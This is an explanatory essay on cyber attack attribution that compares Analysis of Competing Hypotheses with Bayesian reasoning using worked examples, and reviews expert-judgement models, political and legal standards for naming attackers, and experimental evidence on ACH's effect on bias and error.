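The British Ministry of Defence's handbook does better by asking how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. But according to Dhami and colleagues, analysts then convert each answer to a score, from 0 for under 10% to 4 for over 75%, and add up the scores. A would score only one point more than its rivals on the comments. A clue with probabilities of 95% under one hypothesis and 60% under another would also produce a difference of at least one point, although its likelihood ratio is only 1.6.

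The line between −1 and −2 is also vague. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts, X, Y and Z, who agree that five clues count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All of them give A a total of −5. X readily uses −2 and gives B −6, Y gives it −5, and Z, who saves −2 for extreme cases, gives it −3. So X prefers A, Y has a tie and Z prefers B, although they agree about the evidence. (The paper prints X's and Z's verdicts the wrong way round, but the point survives.)

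Not all critics of ACH want numerical probabilities. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticizes Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson for offering psychological tools without a theory of knowledge. It argues for abductive reasoning, which means looking for the explanation that best accounts for the facts.

This is the easiest defect in ACH to repair. An agency could define consistency as the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, as Heuer once suggested, and have analysts write that probability in the cell.

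### Bayes' rule and the stolen aircraft designs

Analysts then combine the evidence with Bayes' rule instead of adding it up. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Zlotnick, describes CIA tests of the rule in its odds form, where the prior odds times the likelihood ratio give the new odds. Once the starting odds were set, the analysts judged only likelihood ratios, and a computer stored the current odds and updated them with each new item. Zlotnick saw a psychological advantage in having analysts assume each hypothesis in turn and judge how probable the evidence would be, because they don't have to keep defending an earlier conclusion. He also cited research suggesting that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them.

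In the invented theft of aircraft designs, the suspects were state A (H1), another state posing as A (H2) and a non-state actor (H3). The probabilities below are also invented.

| Evidence | H1 | H2 | H3 | H1 against H2 | H1 against H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: code comments in A's language | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| E2: TTPs that match a group with ties to A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
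| E3: a previously unknown software flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| E4: a target that A is thought to want | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| **All four multiplied** | **0.108** | **0.054** | **0.0002** | **2** | **540** |

Two analysts, Ruth and Omar, accept every number in the table but start with different priors. Ruth already suspects A, so she gives it 70%, an impostor 5% and a non-state actor 25%. Omar thinks criminals carry out most thefts of this kind, so he starts with 20%, 10% and 70%. Each analyst multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by its figure in the bottom row, then divides the three products by their total so that they sum to one.

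Ruth ends with 96.5% for state A, 3.4% for an impostor and 0.1% for a non-state actor. Omar ends with 79.6%, 19.9% and 0.5%. They now agree that a criminal gang is very unlikely, although Omar first thought it was the best explanation. They still disagree about how likely a false flag is, because the evidence does little to confirm it or rule it out.

As in the matrix, only E4 separates A from the impostor, since a competent impostor would reproduce the other three clues. Those clues have likelihood ratios of 1, so they leave the odds unchanged, as would a hundred more like them. E4 has a ratio of 2 because an impostor has its own priorities and would choose A's favourite target half as often as A would. It doubles Ruth's odds of A against an impostor from 14 to 28, and Omar's from 2 to 4.

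Omar's probability of a false flag still rises, from 10% to 19.9%, because the evidence nearly eliminates criminals and some of their probability shifts to the false-flag hypothesis. An analyst who counts every Russian comment or Chinese working day as evidence against a false flag gets the direction of this effect wrong.

The calculation also shows why "state A did not do it" is a poor hypothesis. Zlotnick calls such hypotheses catch-alls and gives the example of a large country that moves troops to a small neighbour's border. The movements look like strong evidence of invasion, but they barely shift the odds if earlier threats have already convinced the analyst that the only alternative is heavy pressure without invasion. The troop movements are nearly as probable under that alternative.

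The same thing happens to Ruth if she merges the impostor and the non-state actor into "not A". At the start, most of the probability of "not A" is on criminals, and comments in A's language are 2.25 times as probable under A as under "not A". After she has taken E1, E2 and E3 into account, almost all of it is on the impostor. One more clue as probable as E1 under each of the original hypotheses would then be only about 1.02 times as probable under A as under "not A".

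### Priors and clues that travel together

ACH has no step for including prior probabilities. Dhami and colleagues point out that its answers will therefore differ from those given by Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others, as is normal in attribution. In their experiment, the problem stated how common each answer was, but only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took this into account, compared with 13 of 25 in a group with no assigned technique.

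If an analyst leaves out the prior but still wants to know how probable the answer is, they are in effect giving every hypothesis the same prior. With the table above, equal priors give state A 67% and an impostor 33%. Few people think that, before seeing the evidence, a theft of this kind is as likely to be a false flag as the work of the obvious state. Equal priors also depend on how the analyst writes the list. If the analyst lists two possible impostor states instead of one, A falls from 67% to 50% without any new evidence. These problems remain even if, as a defender of ACH could argue, a method without priors might be fairer because suspicions about rival states come in through the prior.

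*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH also doesn't explain how to handle related clues. It cites an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap obvious.

Bayes' rule can handle the overlap if the analyst takes earlier clues into account when judging each new one. In the aircraft case, a criminal gang's leaked toolkit might explain both the comments and the habits. For E2, the analyst should therefore estimate how probable A's habits are given that a non-state actor did it and that the comments have already turned up. If that probability is 0.5 instead of 0.1, Omar's probability for a non-state actor rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. That is still small, but ignoring the overlap across a dozen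 related clues would make the analyst very confident in a wrong answer.

The critics' own record on correlated evidence is mixed. Mandel and colleagues calculated the correct answers in their experiment by assuming that the clues were independent, although they found no sign that the analysts had assumed otherwise. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a version of Bayes' rule that breaks the problem into parts, and found that neither method helped people deal with correlated evidence. Bayes' rule can account for overlap between pieces of evidence, but only if someone notices the overlap.

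### Repairing the answers afterwards

Two further proposals apply to the probabilities an analyst produces and don't change the reasoning behind them. Both can be used whether the probabilities come from an ACH matrix, a Bayesian calculation or an educated guess.

The simpler one makes the probabilities sum to 100%, as they must if exactly one hypothesis on the list is true. People who judge hypotheses separately often reach a total above 100%, because a case for each comes to mind when they think about it. As Karvetski and Mandel note, ACH doesn't check for this because it never makes the probabilities explicit.

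In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an analyst assigns four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The repair replaces them with the closest set of numbers that sums to one, here by subtracting 0.05 from each to get 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. If subtraction would push a small probability below zero, a computer has to find the closest set that sums to one and has no negative numbers.

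Dividing each number by 1.2 is easier and gives roughly 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. Division preserves the ratios between the probabilities, so it lowers small ones less than subtraction does. This matters for a false flag hypothesis, which often starts with a small probability that subtraction could reduce to zero.

The other repair is to average several analysts' answers. Ruth's and Omar's average to about 88% for state A, 12% for an impostor and 0.3% for a non-state actor. Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel, as when one analyst puts A too high and another puts it too low. Mandel and colleagues got most of the benefit from as few as three analysts. But averaging random numbers shrank the errors about as much, so not all of the gain came from pooled knowledge.

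They also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers came closer to summing to 100%, but this did no better than a plain average. Under their formula, someone who answered 50% for all four hypotheses would have counted for about 8% as much as someone whose answers summed to 100%.

Both repairs suit attribution because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Forecasters can learn from their results that they are too cautious and correct for it, but a security company may never find out whether it named the right state. However, neither repair removes an error that all the analysts share. If they all overestimate the probability that state A is responsible, their average will also be too high, even if the probabilities sum to one.

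Agencies can use both the matrix and the repairs, because the repairs come last. In the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) similarly want to align forecasting methods with structured techniques.

### Probabilities nobody has measured

Supporters of ACH can ask where the 0.6 in the table of probabilities came from. Nobody has counted how often state A's hackers leave comments in their own language, let alone how often impostors plant such comments. ACH's minus sign is crude, but readers can see that it is, whereas they may mistake "79.6%" for a measurement.

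The best public data support the complaint. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) analysed two open catalogues of what security companies have reported about threat groups. In MITRE's ATT&CK, the better-known of the two, only 34% of the 152 groups had a technique that no other group used, while 79 groups had tricked victims into opening a malicious file. Software looked more distinctive, with 73% of groups having some of their own, but in Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, the figure was only 24%. Combining the catalogues and adding more techniques and exploited flaws from the underlying reports still left 64% of groups with nothing unique.

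A habit can be useful evidence without being unique to one group, since a likelihood ratio of 6 requires only that one group shows it six times as often as another. But the catalogues don't supply these frequencies, because they record whether a group has ever used a technique, not the share of its operations that used it. They are also incomplete, and 46% of the techniques in ATT&CK had no group attached to them.

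Weinberg (2026), in *ARCANE*, tested a model that relies on an assumed likelihood formula. The model tries to recognise intruders from hidden trackers in stolen files, which report back when someone opens them. Weinberg simulated 96 campaigns by eight fictional state groups, with habits based on published profiles. The model gave each group an equal prior of 12.5% and converted similarity to past campaigns into a likelihood of 0.50 plus 0.45 times a similarity score. It named the right group 30.7% of the time. A simpler method, which compared each campaign with every group's average profile, was right 43.2% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance.

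Weinberg blames the result on the groups' overlapping habits, and two of the fictional Chinese groups were almost indistinguishable. The model's confidence was appropriately low, averaging 13.7% for the group it named, barely above its starting level.

Bayesians have faced this objection for half a century. Critics said that analysts would disagree about the exact figures. Zlotnick reported the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes how the CIA used the method in the 1970s to estimate the chance of war between Israel and its neighbours, among other conflicts. He concedes that political events have no objective probabilities and warns against reading too much precision into the numbers. The CIA's reports therefore showed the range of estimates, so readers could see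 how much the analysts disagreed.

In one of Schweitzer's examples, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning an attack on Syria. An Israeli minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges this statement 99% probable if an attack is coming and 80% probable if not, which raises the chance of an attack to only 12%. Writing down both probabilities makes it harder to overreact to the speech.

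The analyst also runs sensitivity tests, changing the doubtful numbers to see whether the conclusion holds. The results below are the probabilities that state A, an impostor or a non-state actor was responsible, in that order.

| Assumption | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 96.5%, 3.4%, 0.1% | 79.6%, 19.9%, 0.5% |
| An impostor is as likely as A to pick this target | 93.3%, 6.7%, 0.1% | 66.4%, 33.2%, 0.4% |
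| All four clues are three times as probable under a non-state actor | 91.8%, 3.3%, 4.9% | 56.3%, 14.1%, 29.6% |

The last row shows why the 0.5% is too fragile to publish on its own. Four errors of plausible size, all in the same direction, multiply to a factor of 81 and bring the probability that criminals were responsible back up to 30%. Changing one number at a time would have missed most of that effect. Omar could honestly report that state A is the most probable culprit, with a probability between 55% and 80%, and that the answer depends on how unusual these clues would be for a criminal gang. This is less precise than 79.6%, but more useful to a reader than a total of −5.

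In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends structured techniques because they leave a record others can review, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. That is a good reason to write down one's judgements, but it favours probabilities at least as much as pluses and minuses, because a colleague who thinks that a 0.3 should be 0.6 can calculate exactly how the change affects the conclusion.

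Measurements could also replace some of the guesses. Schweitzer describes analysts who identified military units from aerial photographs. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance in an infantry unit. The analysts started with informed guesses at these probabilities and later supplemented them with a study of known units. Security companies could similarly count how often each group's habits appear in its known operations. This will be much harder for false flags, because records attribute the successful ones to the wrong actor.

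Explicit numbers don't keep an analyst's expectations out of the likelihoods, though. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, refugees reported seeing what looked like missiles near Havana. Zlotnick notes that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would also tend to disbelieve the refugees, so the report couldn't change the analyst's mind. Schweitzer found that analysts who disliked the direction in which their estimates were moving showed a slight tendency to manipulate them. A colleague who sees a likelihood of 0.3 on paper can challenge it if it looks wrong, but needs to know how the hackers work to propose a better number.

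## The case for expert judgement and institutions

ACH and Bayes' rule help analysts weigh evidence they already have. Defenders of expert judgement think the serious failures usually happen before or after that stage, when nobody finds the decisive clue, investigators run out of time, or a minister announces more than the investigation established. These defenders would rather spend money on skilled people, better sources and outside checks than on better methods for weighing evidence.

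### Layers of questions

Rid and Buchanan give the best-known account of this view. Their Q Model is a large chart of questions in three layers. They chose not to make it a flowchart or a checklist because the investigators they consulted thought no fixed sequence could fit the variety of real cases.

On the **tactical** layer, technical specialists work out how the intruders got in, what they looked for and how hard they tried to hide. In 2011, intruders broke into the security company RSA through an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan", which an employee retrieved from the junk folder and opened. The origin, wording and choice of recipients of such an email are all clues.

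The **operational** layer concerns the kind of operation and the kind of attacker that could have run it. Analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence and knowledge of the region to develop competing hypotheses. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, had to test it on the same model of centrifuge that Iran used. Few governments could have obtained those machines, and probably no criminal gang could.

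On the **strategic** layer, senior analysts and political leaders judge who was responsible and why. The damage may mislead them, because a brief power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something worse, or an accident during reconnaissance. Rid and Buchanan also want leaders to challenge the preliminary conclusions and, in serious cases, to have a separate "red team" redo the whole analysis.

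An investigation can start on any layer. Sometimes technicians look for an unnoticed intrusion because of an intercept or a hunch about a foreign government. This is realistic, but the technicians may then know whom they are expected to find.

One of Rid and Buchanan's examples shows what skill can add. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was tracking an intruder who used the name "cpyy", which registration data connected to Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder named "office" contained pictures of military hats and buildings. From these he identified the Shanghai headquarters of the Chinese army's Unit 61486. Arranging the earlier clues in a matrix would not have revealed the unit's name.

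The last part of the model is communication. Rid and Buchanan want governments to publish more of their evidence, because it makes accusations more credible, helps other defenders and lets outsiders improve the analysis. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran's cyber activities a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta had given no evidence for one. Publication can also produce new evidence, since investigators can watch how the intruders react. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. A slower shutdown may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

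### Skill, time and stakes

Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skill and resources, the time they have and the sophistication of the intruder. The political stakes largely determine the resources, which is what Rid and Buchanan mean by "attribution is what states make of it". A government will spend heavily to find out who crippled an oil company, but it may not investigate a break-in that did no obvious harm.

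They are suspicious of formal methods, and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". They would presumably dislike Omar's 79.6%.

Much of this is plausible, but Rid and Buchanan did not measure it or count how often skilled teams named the right culprit. They relied on published reports, mostly from companies, and on conversations with practitioners, who could be expected to rate skill above checklists.

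They also disagree with Heuer less than they seem to, since their model includes competing hypotheses and a search for alternative explanations. But the model has no rule for combining the answers, so two expert teams could work through every question on the chart, agree on the facts and still name different states.

### Deciding whether to say so

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat publicly naming an intruder as a political decision, separate from identifying the intruder, which should depend on what the government hopes to achieve. It may want to establish a norm, deter the intruder, disrupt the intruder's work, get defenders to act, or strengthen ties with allies. An agency may also want to protect its budget and responsibilities by showing what it can do.

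Publicity seems to disrupt operations more effectively than it deters them. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine threat groups, which found that disclosures failed to deter similar behaviour but were followed by pauses. According to Rid and Buchanan, the APT1 activity described in Mandiant's public report stopped for 41 days after the report and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after it.

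Egloff and Smeets then list what helps or hinders an announcement. Certainty matters, but so does the risk of showing the intruder how the government found out. Officials also have to consider how serious the intrusion was, their relations with the other state, the timing, and what they can do next.

Their main example began in The Hague in April 2018. Dutch officers caught four men from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The men had equipment for breaking into the organisation's network, and the Dutch later displayed a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to Moscow airport. The government had strong evidence from the start but waited until October to tell the public, which let it choose the timing and coordinate with allies.

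Egloff and Smeets observe that allied governments hack each other all the time but have good reasons not to accuse each other in public. Published attributions are therefore a biased sample of intrusions, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to calculate a prior. If Ruth based her 70% prior for state A on past accusations, it partly reflects whom governments were willing to accuse.

Egloff and Smeets assume that leaders do not intentionally name the wrong state. This leaves out the more ordinary danger that a minister who wants a culprit named before a summit will pressure analysts without asking anyone to lie.

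### A body without governments

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft-sponsored RAND study, proposes moving part of the work of attribution from governments to a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. This permanent body of 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations around the world would investigate major incidents and publish its findings, but leave any punishment to others.

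The proposed body would exclude governments as members because states often refuse to show the evidence behind their accusations, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. States could still volunteer information, but the count by Grindal and colleagues suggests that private investigators can manage without it in many cases.

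The procedure would work as follows:

1. A victim asks for an investigation and gives access to its systems. The Consortium chooses its cases, and a minority of members could be enough to accept one.
2. Members analyse the evidence independently before they compare conclusions. A small team leads the technical work, and other members try to find faults in it.
3. The members look for a consensus. If they fail, they record majority and minority opinions, as the US Supreme Court does.
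4. The parties concerned see the main findings before publication and can respond.
5. The Consortium publishes its evidence and its level of confidence. If it cannot reach a confident answer without government intelligence, it says so.

Davis and colleagues want a permanent body because intruders reuse tools and servers for years, so investigators need to remember earlier cases. A shared record would also reduce confusion over names. One US government report listed nearly 50 alternative names connected with Russia's intelligence services.

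The study barely discusses funding, and the members it suggests include CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Huawei, which many governments would not regard as neutral. Davis and colleagues hope that a diverse membership would dilute national loyalties, but it might equally lead some members to dissent in every important case.

Nobody appears to have built the Consortium. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019 with Microsoft among its backers, has concentrated on helping victims and documenting the harm attacks cause. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) still describes a system in which the injured state usually investigates for itself and decides when to present its evidence.

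### How much proof is enough

The amount of proof an attribution needs depends on what someone will do with it. Suppose that acting against the right state brings a benefit $B$, and acting against the wrong one does harm $H$. If $p$ is the probability that the suspect is guilty, acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Warning other aircraft makers about state A's methods might do ten times as much good if A is guilty as it does harm if A is innocent. The warning is then worthwhile if the probability that A is guilty is above about 9%. If retaliation would do nine times as much harm to an innocent state as good against a guilty one, that threshold rises to 90%. Omar's estimate of 55–80% is high enough for the warning but too low for retaliation.

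Real institutions do not use this formula, but their requirements differ in a similar way.

| Use | What the accuser must establish | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a network | Which tools and habits to look for | Defenders, by trying them |
| Public accusation | No standard fixed by law | Other governments, companies and the press |
| EU sanctions | A legally sound case against the people or bodies on the list | The EU's courts, if a target sues |
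| Criminal conviction | A particular person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal court, if the suspect appears |
| Countermeasures against a state | A breach of international law by that state | Initially only the state that acts, at its own legal risk |

Defenders often do not need to know who is behind an operation. Kaspersky named neither a suspect nor a country in its 2013 reports on two spying operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, yet both operations disappeared. Naming a state can still help defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said the agency had publicly linked the exploitation of one software flaw to the GRU because administrators fix a flaw faster when they know a state is exploiting it.

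Sanctions need firmer grounds. EuRepoC's *Attribution a major challenge for EU cyber sanctions* explains that targets of EU sanctions, which include travel bans and financial restrictions, can challenge them before the European Court of Justice. American prosecutors need only probable cause to obtain an indictment. Davis and colleagues point out that foreign officials are unlikely to face extradition, so a trial may never test the evidence.

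Holding a state legally responsible requires more proof, and a different kind. Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell examined the gap between technical and legal attribution in a 2020 article in the *European Journal of International Law*. Drawing on that article, Chen and colleagues explain that forensic work supplies facts about an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure but does not by itself establish that a state is responsible.

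Whether a state is legally responsible for a cyber operation depends on its relationship with the operator. If a military officer uses official systems to shut down a foreign power grid, the state is responsible even if the officer had no authorisation. It is not responsible for an officer who hacks purely for private gain. A private hacker's acts are attributed to the state only in certain circumstances, chiefly when the hacker follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control". Approving an act afterwards does not make a state responsible unless the state clearly adopts the act as its own.

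In Lin's example, investigators could be certain that George was at the keyboard and that his boss had dined with Ivan of the FSB, and still have no legal case against Russia. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a scale by the security scholar Jason Healey with ten degrees of state involvement, from a government that would help stop an intrusion to one that runs it with its own forces and outside proxies. A matrix column headed "state A did it" may cover several of these degrees. AI complicates the legal question because systems that act with little human intervention can make it harder to identify the person whose conduct the law would attribute to the state.

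Chen and colleagues describe four standards of proof that courts and tribunals use, from strictest to weakest: proof beyond reasonable doubt, clear and convincing evidence, a preponderance of evidence, and *prima facie* evidence, which suffices unless someone rebuts it. They say the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger proof the more severe its planned response.

The Chinese and European members of their group disagreed about how far this binds a state outside court. The Europeans hold that international law sets no particular standard there, but that a state which retaliates against the wrong target may itself break the law. The Chinese members want a minimum threshold, though they are unsure whether anyone can define it. Governments have offered phrases such as Germany's "a sufficient level of confidence". Brazil says that technical difficulties do not justify a lower standard,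 in a position reproduced by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

A better matrix can help an analyst judge how likely it is that state A was responsible, but it cannot settle these disputes. Someone else has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough for a given purpose.

### Who checks the experts

The weakness of this view is that experts and their employers have interests too. Security companies compete for headlines, so one may gain by disputing a rival's attribution. Davis and colleagues note that the CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye, whose chief executive had reservations about publicising US-backed attacks. Critics have accused Kaspersky of overlooking Russian attacks. AI companies that publish attributions also have commercial interests.

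Bias can also grow inside an organisation. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and managers may tend to produce the findings their superiors expect, and that this problem can worsen as reports move upwards. Experience does little to prevent bias if all the analysts learned from the same cases.

Secret evidence makes all this harder to detect. After the 2016 intrusion at the Democratic National Committee, the US government published several statements and reports, but Davis and colleagues judge that these added little public evidence for the attribution. Chen and colleagues report that no government that has published its view of the law accepts a legal duty to disclose evidence. Some evidence may come from covert searches of another state's networks, which can be unlawful. Among Chen and colleagues, the Chinese members think a state should not base a public attribution on such evidence, while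 the European members think it may, provided it accepts responsibility for the unlawful search.

Defenders of institutions can reply that a matrix would not solve these problems. If an analyst enters "secret intercept, −2" against the false flag hypothesis, an outsider still cannot judge whether the intercept deserves a −2. The whole matrix may also come from one team with one employer, one set of sources and one list of suspects. A second team might find a clue or hypothesis that the first missed. Bellingcat, a group of outside researchers, used public sources to support and refine the findings of the Dutch-led inquiry into the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine.

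This is a good reply if the teams are independent. Suppose five teams choose between two suspects and each has an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five repeat the same earlier label for a threat group, and that label has an 80% chance of being right, the majority also has only an 80% chance of being right. Security companies read each other's reports, and allied governments share intelligence, so five matching attributions may be much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

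Outside review therefore works best when the reviewers can see the original evidence and do not know the first team's answer. The Consortium's members would partly meet these conditions by working independently before seeking a consensus. Davis and colleagues also want them to follow written standards like ODNI's and a published framework that gives less weight to easily forged clues. Each team could complete its own matrix before the teams met. A reviewer could then check whether they had agreed because the evidence was strong or because they had all trusted the same earlier label.

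## Does ACH reduce bias and error?

American intelligence agencies adopted ACH with almost no evidence that it worked. When Cheikes, Brown and colleagues wrote *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* in October 2004, they knew of only one experiment on whether the technique was effective. Researchers have since run several more, most of which compare people who use ACH with people who don't. Some measure bias and others measure error (how far an analyst's answer is from the right one), and a method could reduce either without reducing the other.

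### The first small experiments

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran the only experiment on ACH that Cheikes and colleagues knew of. He gave intelligence analysts two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence, and compared ACH with less formal approaches. ACH helped the analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to the other. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) later called this a "significant advantage", which seems to overstate the result.

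Cheikes and colleagues wanted a problem closer to real analysis, so they emailed 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa to 24 employees of a large research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. There were three possible causes: an unqualified crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

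The experimenters ordered the evidence so that the first 30 items favoured the crewman and the gun captain. Evidence against them came only later, and by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Twelve participants took an ACH tutorial and rated each item against all three causes as they read. The other twelve just read the evidence, reported their confidence after every 15 items, and filled in the matrix at the end.

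Participants gave more weight to evidence that fit their existing beliefs, although they did not misread which way the evidence pointed. ACH reduced this bias, but only among people who had never worked as analysts. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with, and that ACH did not make people more willing to switch hypotheses. Dividing 24 people by both method and experience leaves about six in each group, so the result could easily be due to chance. Some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it. Because nobody has established what caused the explosion, the experiment could not show whether ACH led to better answers.

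Cheikes and colleagues set out partly to repeat a 1989 study in which US Army intelligence analysts had to predict where an enemy would attack. Those analysts often treated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception. An analyst who suspects state A of an intrusion could similarly dismiss every clue that points elsewhere as a false flag. Asking analysts to consider deception can therefore lead them to keep a favourite hypothesis as well as to question it.

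Two other early studies add little evidence. Gregorio Convertino and colleagues gave nine groups of three students a version of ACH designed for teams. All the groups showed confirmation bias, which was stronger when members started with similar beliefs, but every group used ACH, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Donald Kretz and colleagues tested 27 junior engineers and found that ACH did not consistently beat two other techniques. Dhami and colleagues object that neither of those techniques is mainly meant for testing hypotheses.

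### Fifty British analysts

The most informative experiment gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. In separate papers on this experiment, Dhami and colleagues studied the analysts' written working, and Mandel and colleagues studied the analysts' probability estimates.

In the problem, a government has captured a randomly chosen man from a region with four tribes, and the analyst must judge which tribe he belongs to. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analyst also learns how common 12 attributes, such as being under 40 or having a job, are in each tribe, and which of them the man has. A truth serum guarantees that he answered honestly. If the attributes are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

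The experimenters randomly assigned half the analysts to use ACH after half a day's training. The others solved the problem however they liked and took the training afterwards. On average, the analysts had only 14 months' experience.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of which attributes were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
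| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Drew a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the attributes | 0.68 | 0.17 |

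(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst wrote down enough to score.)

ACH did some of what Heuer promised. Analysts who worked along the rows were much better at telling which attributes were useful, and most of them checked how far their conclusion depended on particular items. But they chose the right tribe about as often as the others did, and both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

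Among analysts who did not use ACH, those who judged usefulness well also tended to give more accurate probabilities. Among ACH users, that link almost disappeared. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH users lose the benefit of judging usefulness well when they add up the ratings. They had not predicted the weaker link and want someone to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

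The difference in average error, 0.26 against 0.21, could well be due to chance. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a benefit of 0.02 to a harm of 0.11. This is decent evidence against a large benefit on this kind of problem, but weak evidence of harm. The stronger evidence of harm is that so few ACH users took the population shares into account.

Based on the published figures, an analyst who combined all 12 attributes perfectly but ignored the shares would have put the Acanda first, at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%. The Acanda are the least likely of the four, because so few people belong to their tribe. An analyst who looked only at the shares would also have been wrong, choosing the Dengo.

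ACH's scoring would not have helped much either. Suppose an analyst enters −2 wherever a tribe had a 10% chance of matching the man on an attribute, −1 wherever the chance was 25%, and 0 for anything higher. All four tribes then score −7, which may explain why so many ACH users ranked tribes equal. A defender of ACH can fairly object that this problem happens to produce a tie in the matrix, although applying Bayes' rule to the same numbers shows that one tribe is the most likely.

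### What adjusting and averaging achieved

Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100% and averaged the results across all 50 analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%, from 0.23 to 0.09.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because the starting point was very poor. The table compares the analysts' results with answers that need no analysis, such as writing 25% everywhere or copying out the population shares. The figures for these two follow from the correct probabilities given above.

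| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| The analysts' original probabilities | 0.23 |
| The same, adjusted to sum to 100% | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.14 |
| The population shares, copied out | 0.10 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted and averaged | 0.09 |

Someone who guessed 25% for every tribe would have had a smaller error than the typical analyst had even after the adjustment. Someone who copied the shares from the page would have been nearly as accurate as all 50 analysts combined, but would have named the wrong tribe.

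As Mandel and colleagues acknowledge, averaging random answers reduced the error about as much. Random numbers that sum to 100% average about 25% for each tribe, which is a reasonable answer to this problem. Averaging therefore cuts the error by almost 60%, from 0.33 to 0.14, even when the answers use no knowledge of the problem.

The analysts' average did reflect some knowledge, though. Averaging more analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, whereas averaging more random answers did not. Averaging therefore helped, but the 61% greatly overstates what an agency should expect from it. Mandel and colleagues also caution that they used only one problem, with one set of correct probabilities.

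After the adjustment, analysts who used ACH and those who didn't had almost the same error. The extra error in the ACH group came mostly from probabilities that added up to well over 100%, which a spreadsheet can easily correct.

A later experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin in 2020, suggests that ACH may still reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgements. According to Karvetski and Mandel, participants judged several hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their averaged answers were more accurate before they used it, and the gap widened as the groups got larger. One possible explanation is that ACH pushed people towards the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel.

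The best evidence for pooling judgements comes from real forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of a classified prediction market, in which American analysts estimated the chances of future events and could see the combined estimate. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced conventionally on the same questions. This is encouraging, but forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, which gives them a chance to learn whose judgement to trust that attribution analysts often lack.

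### Doubtful sources

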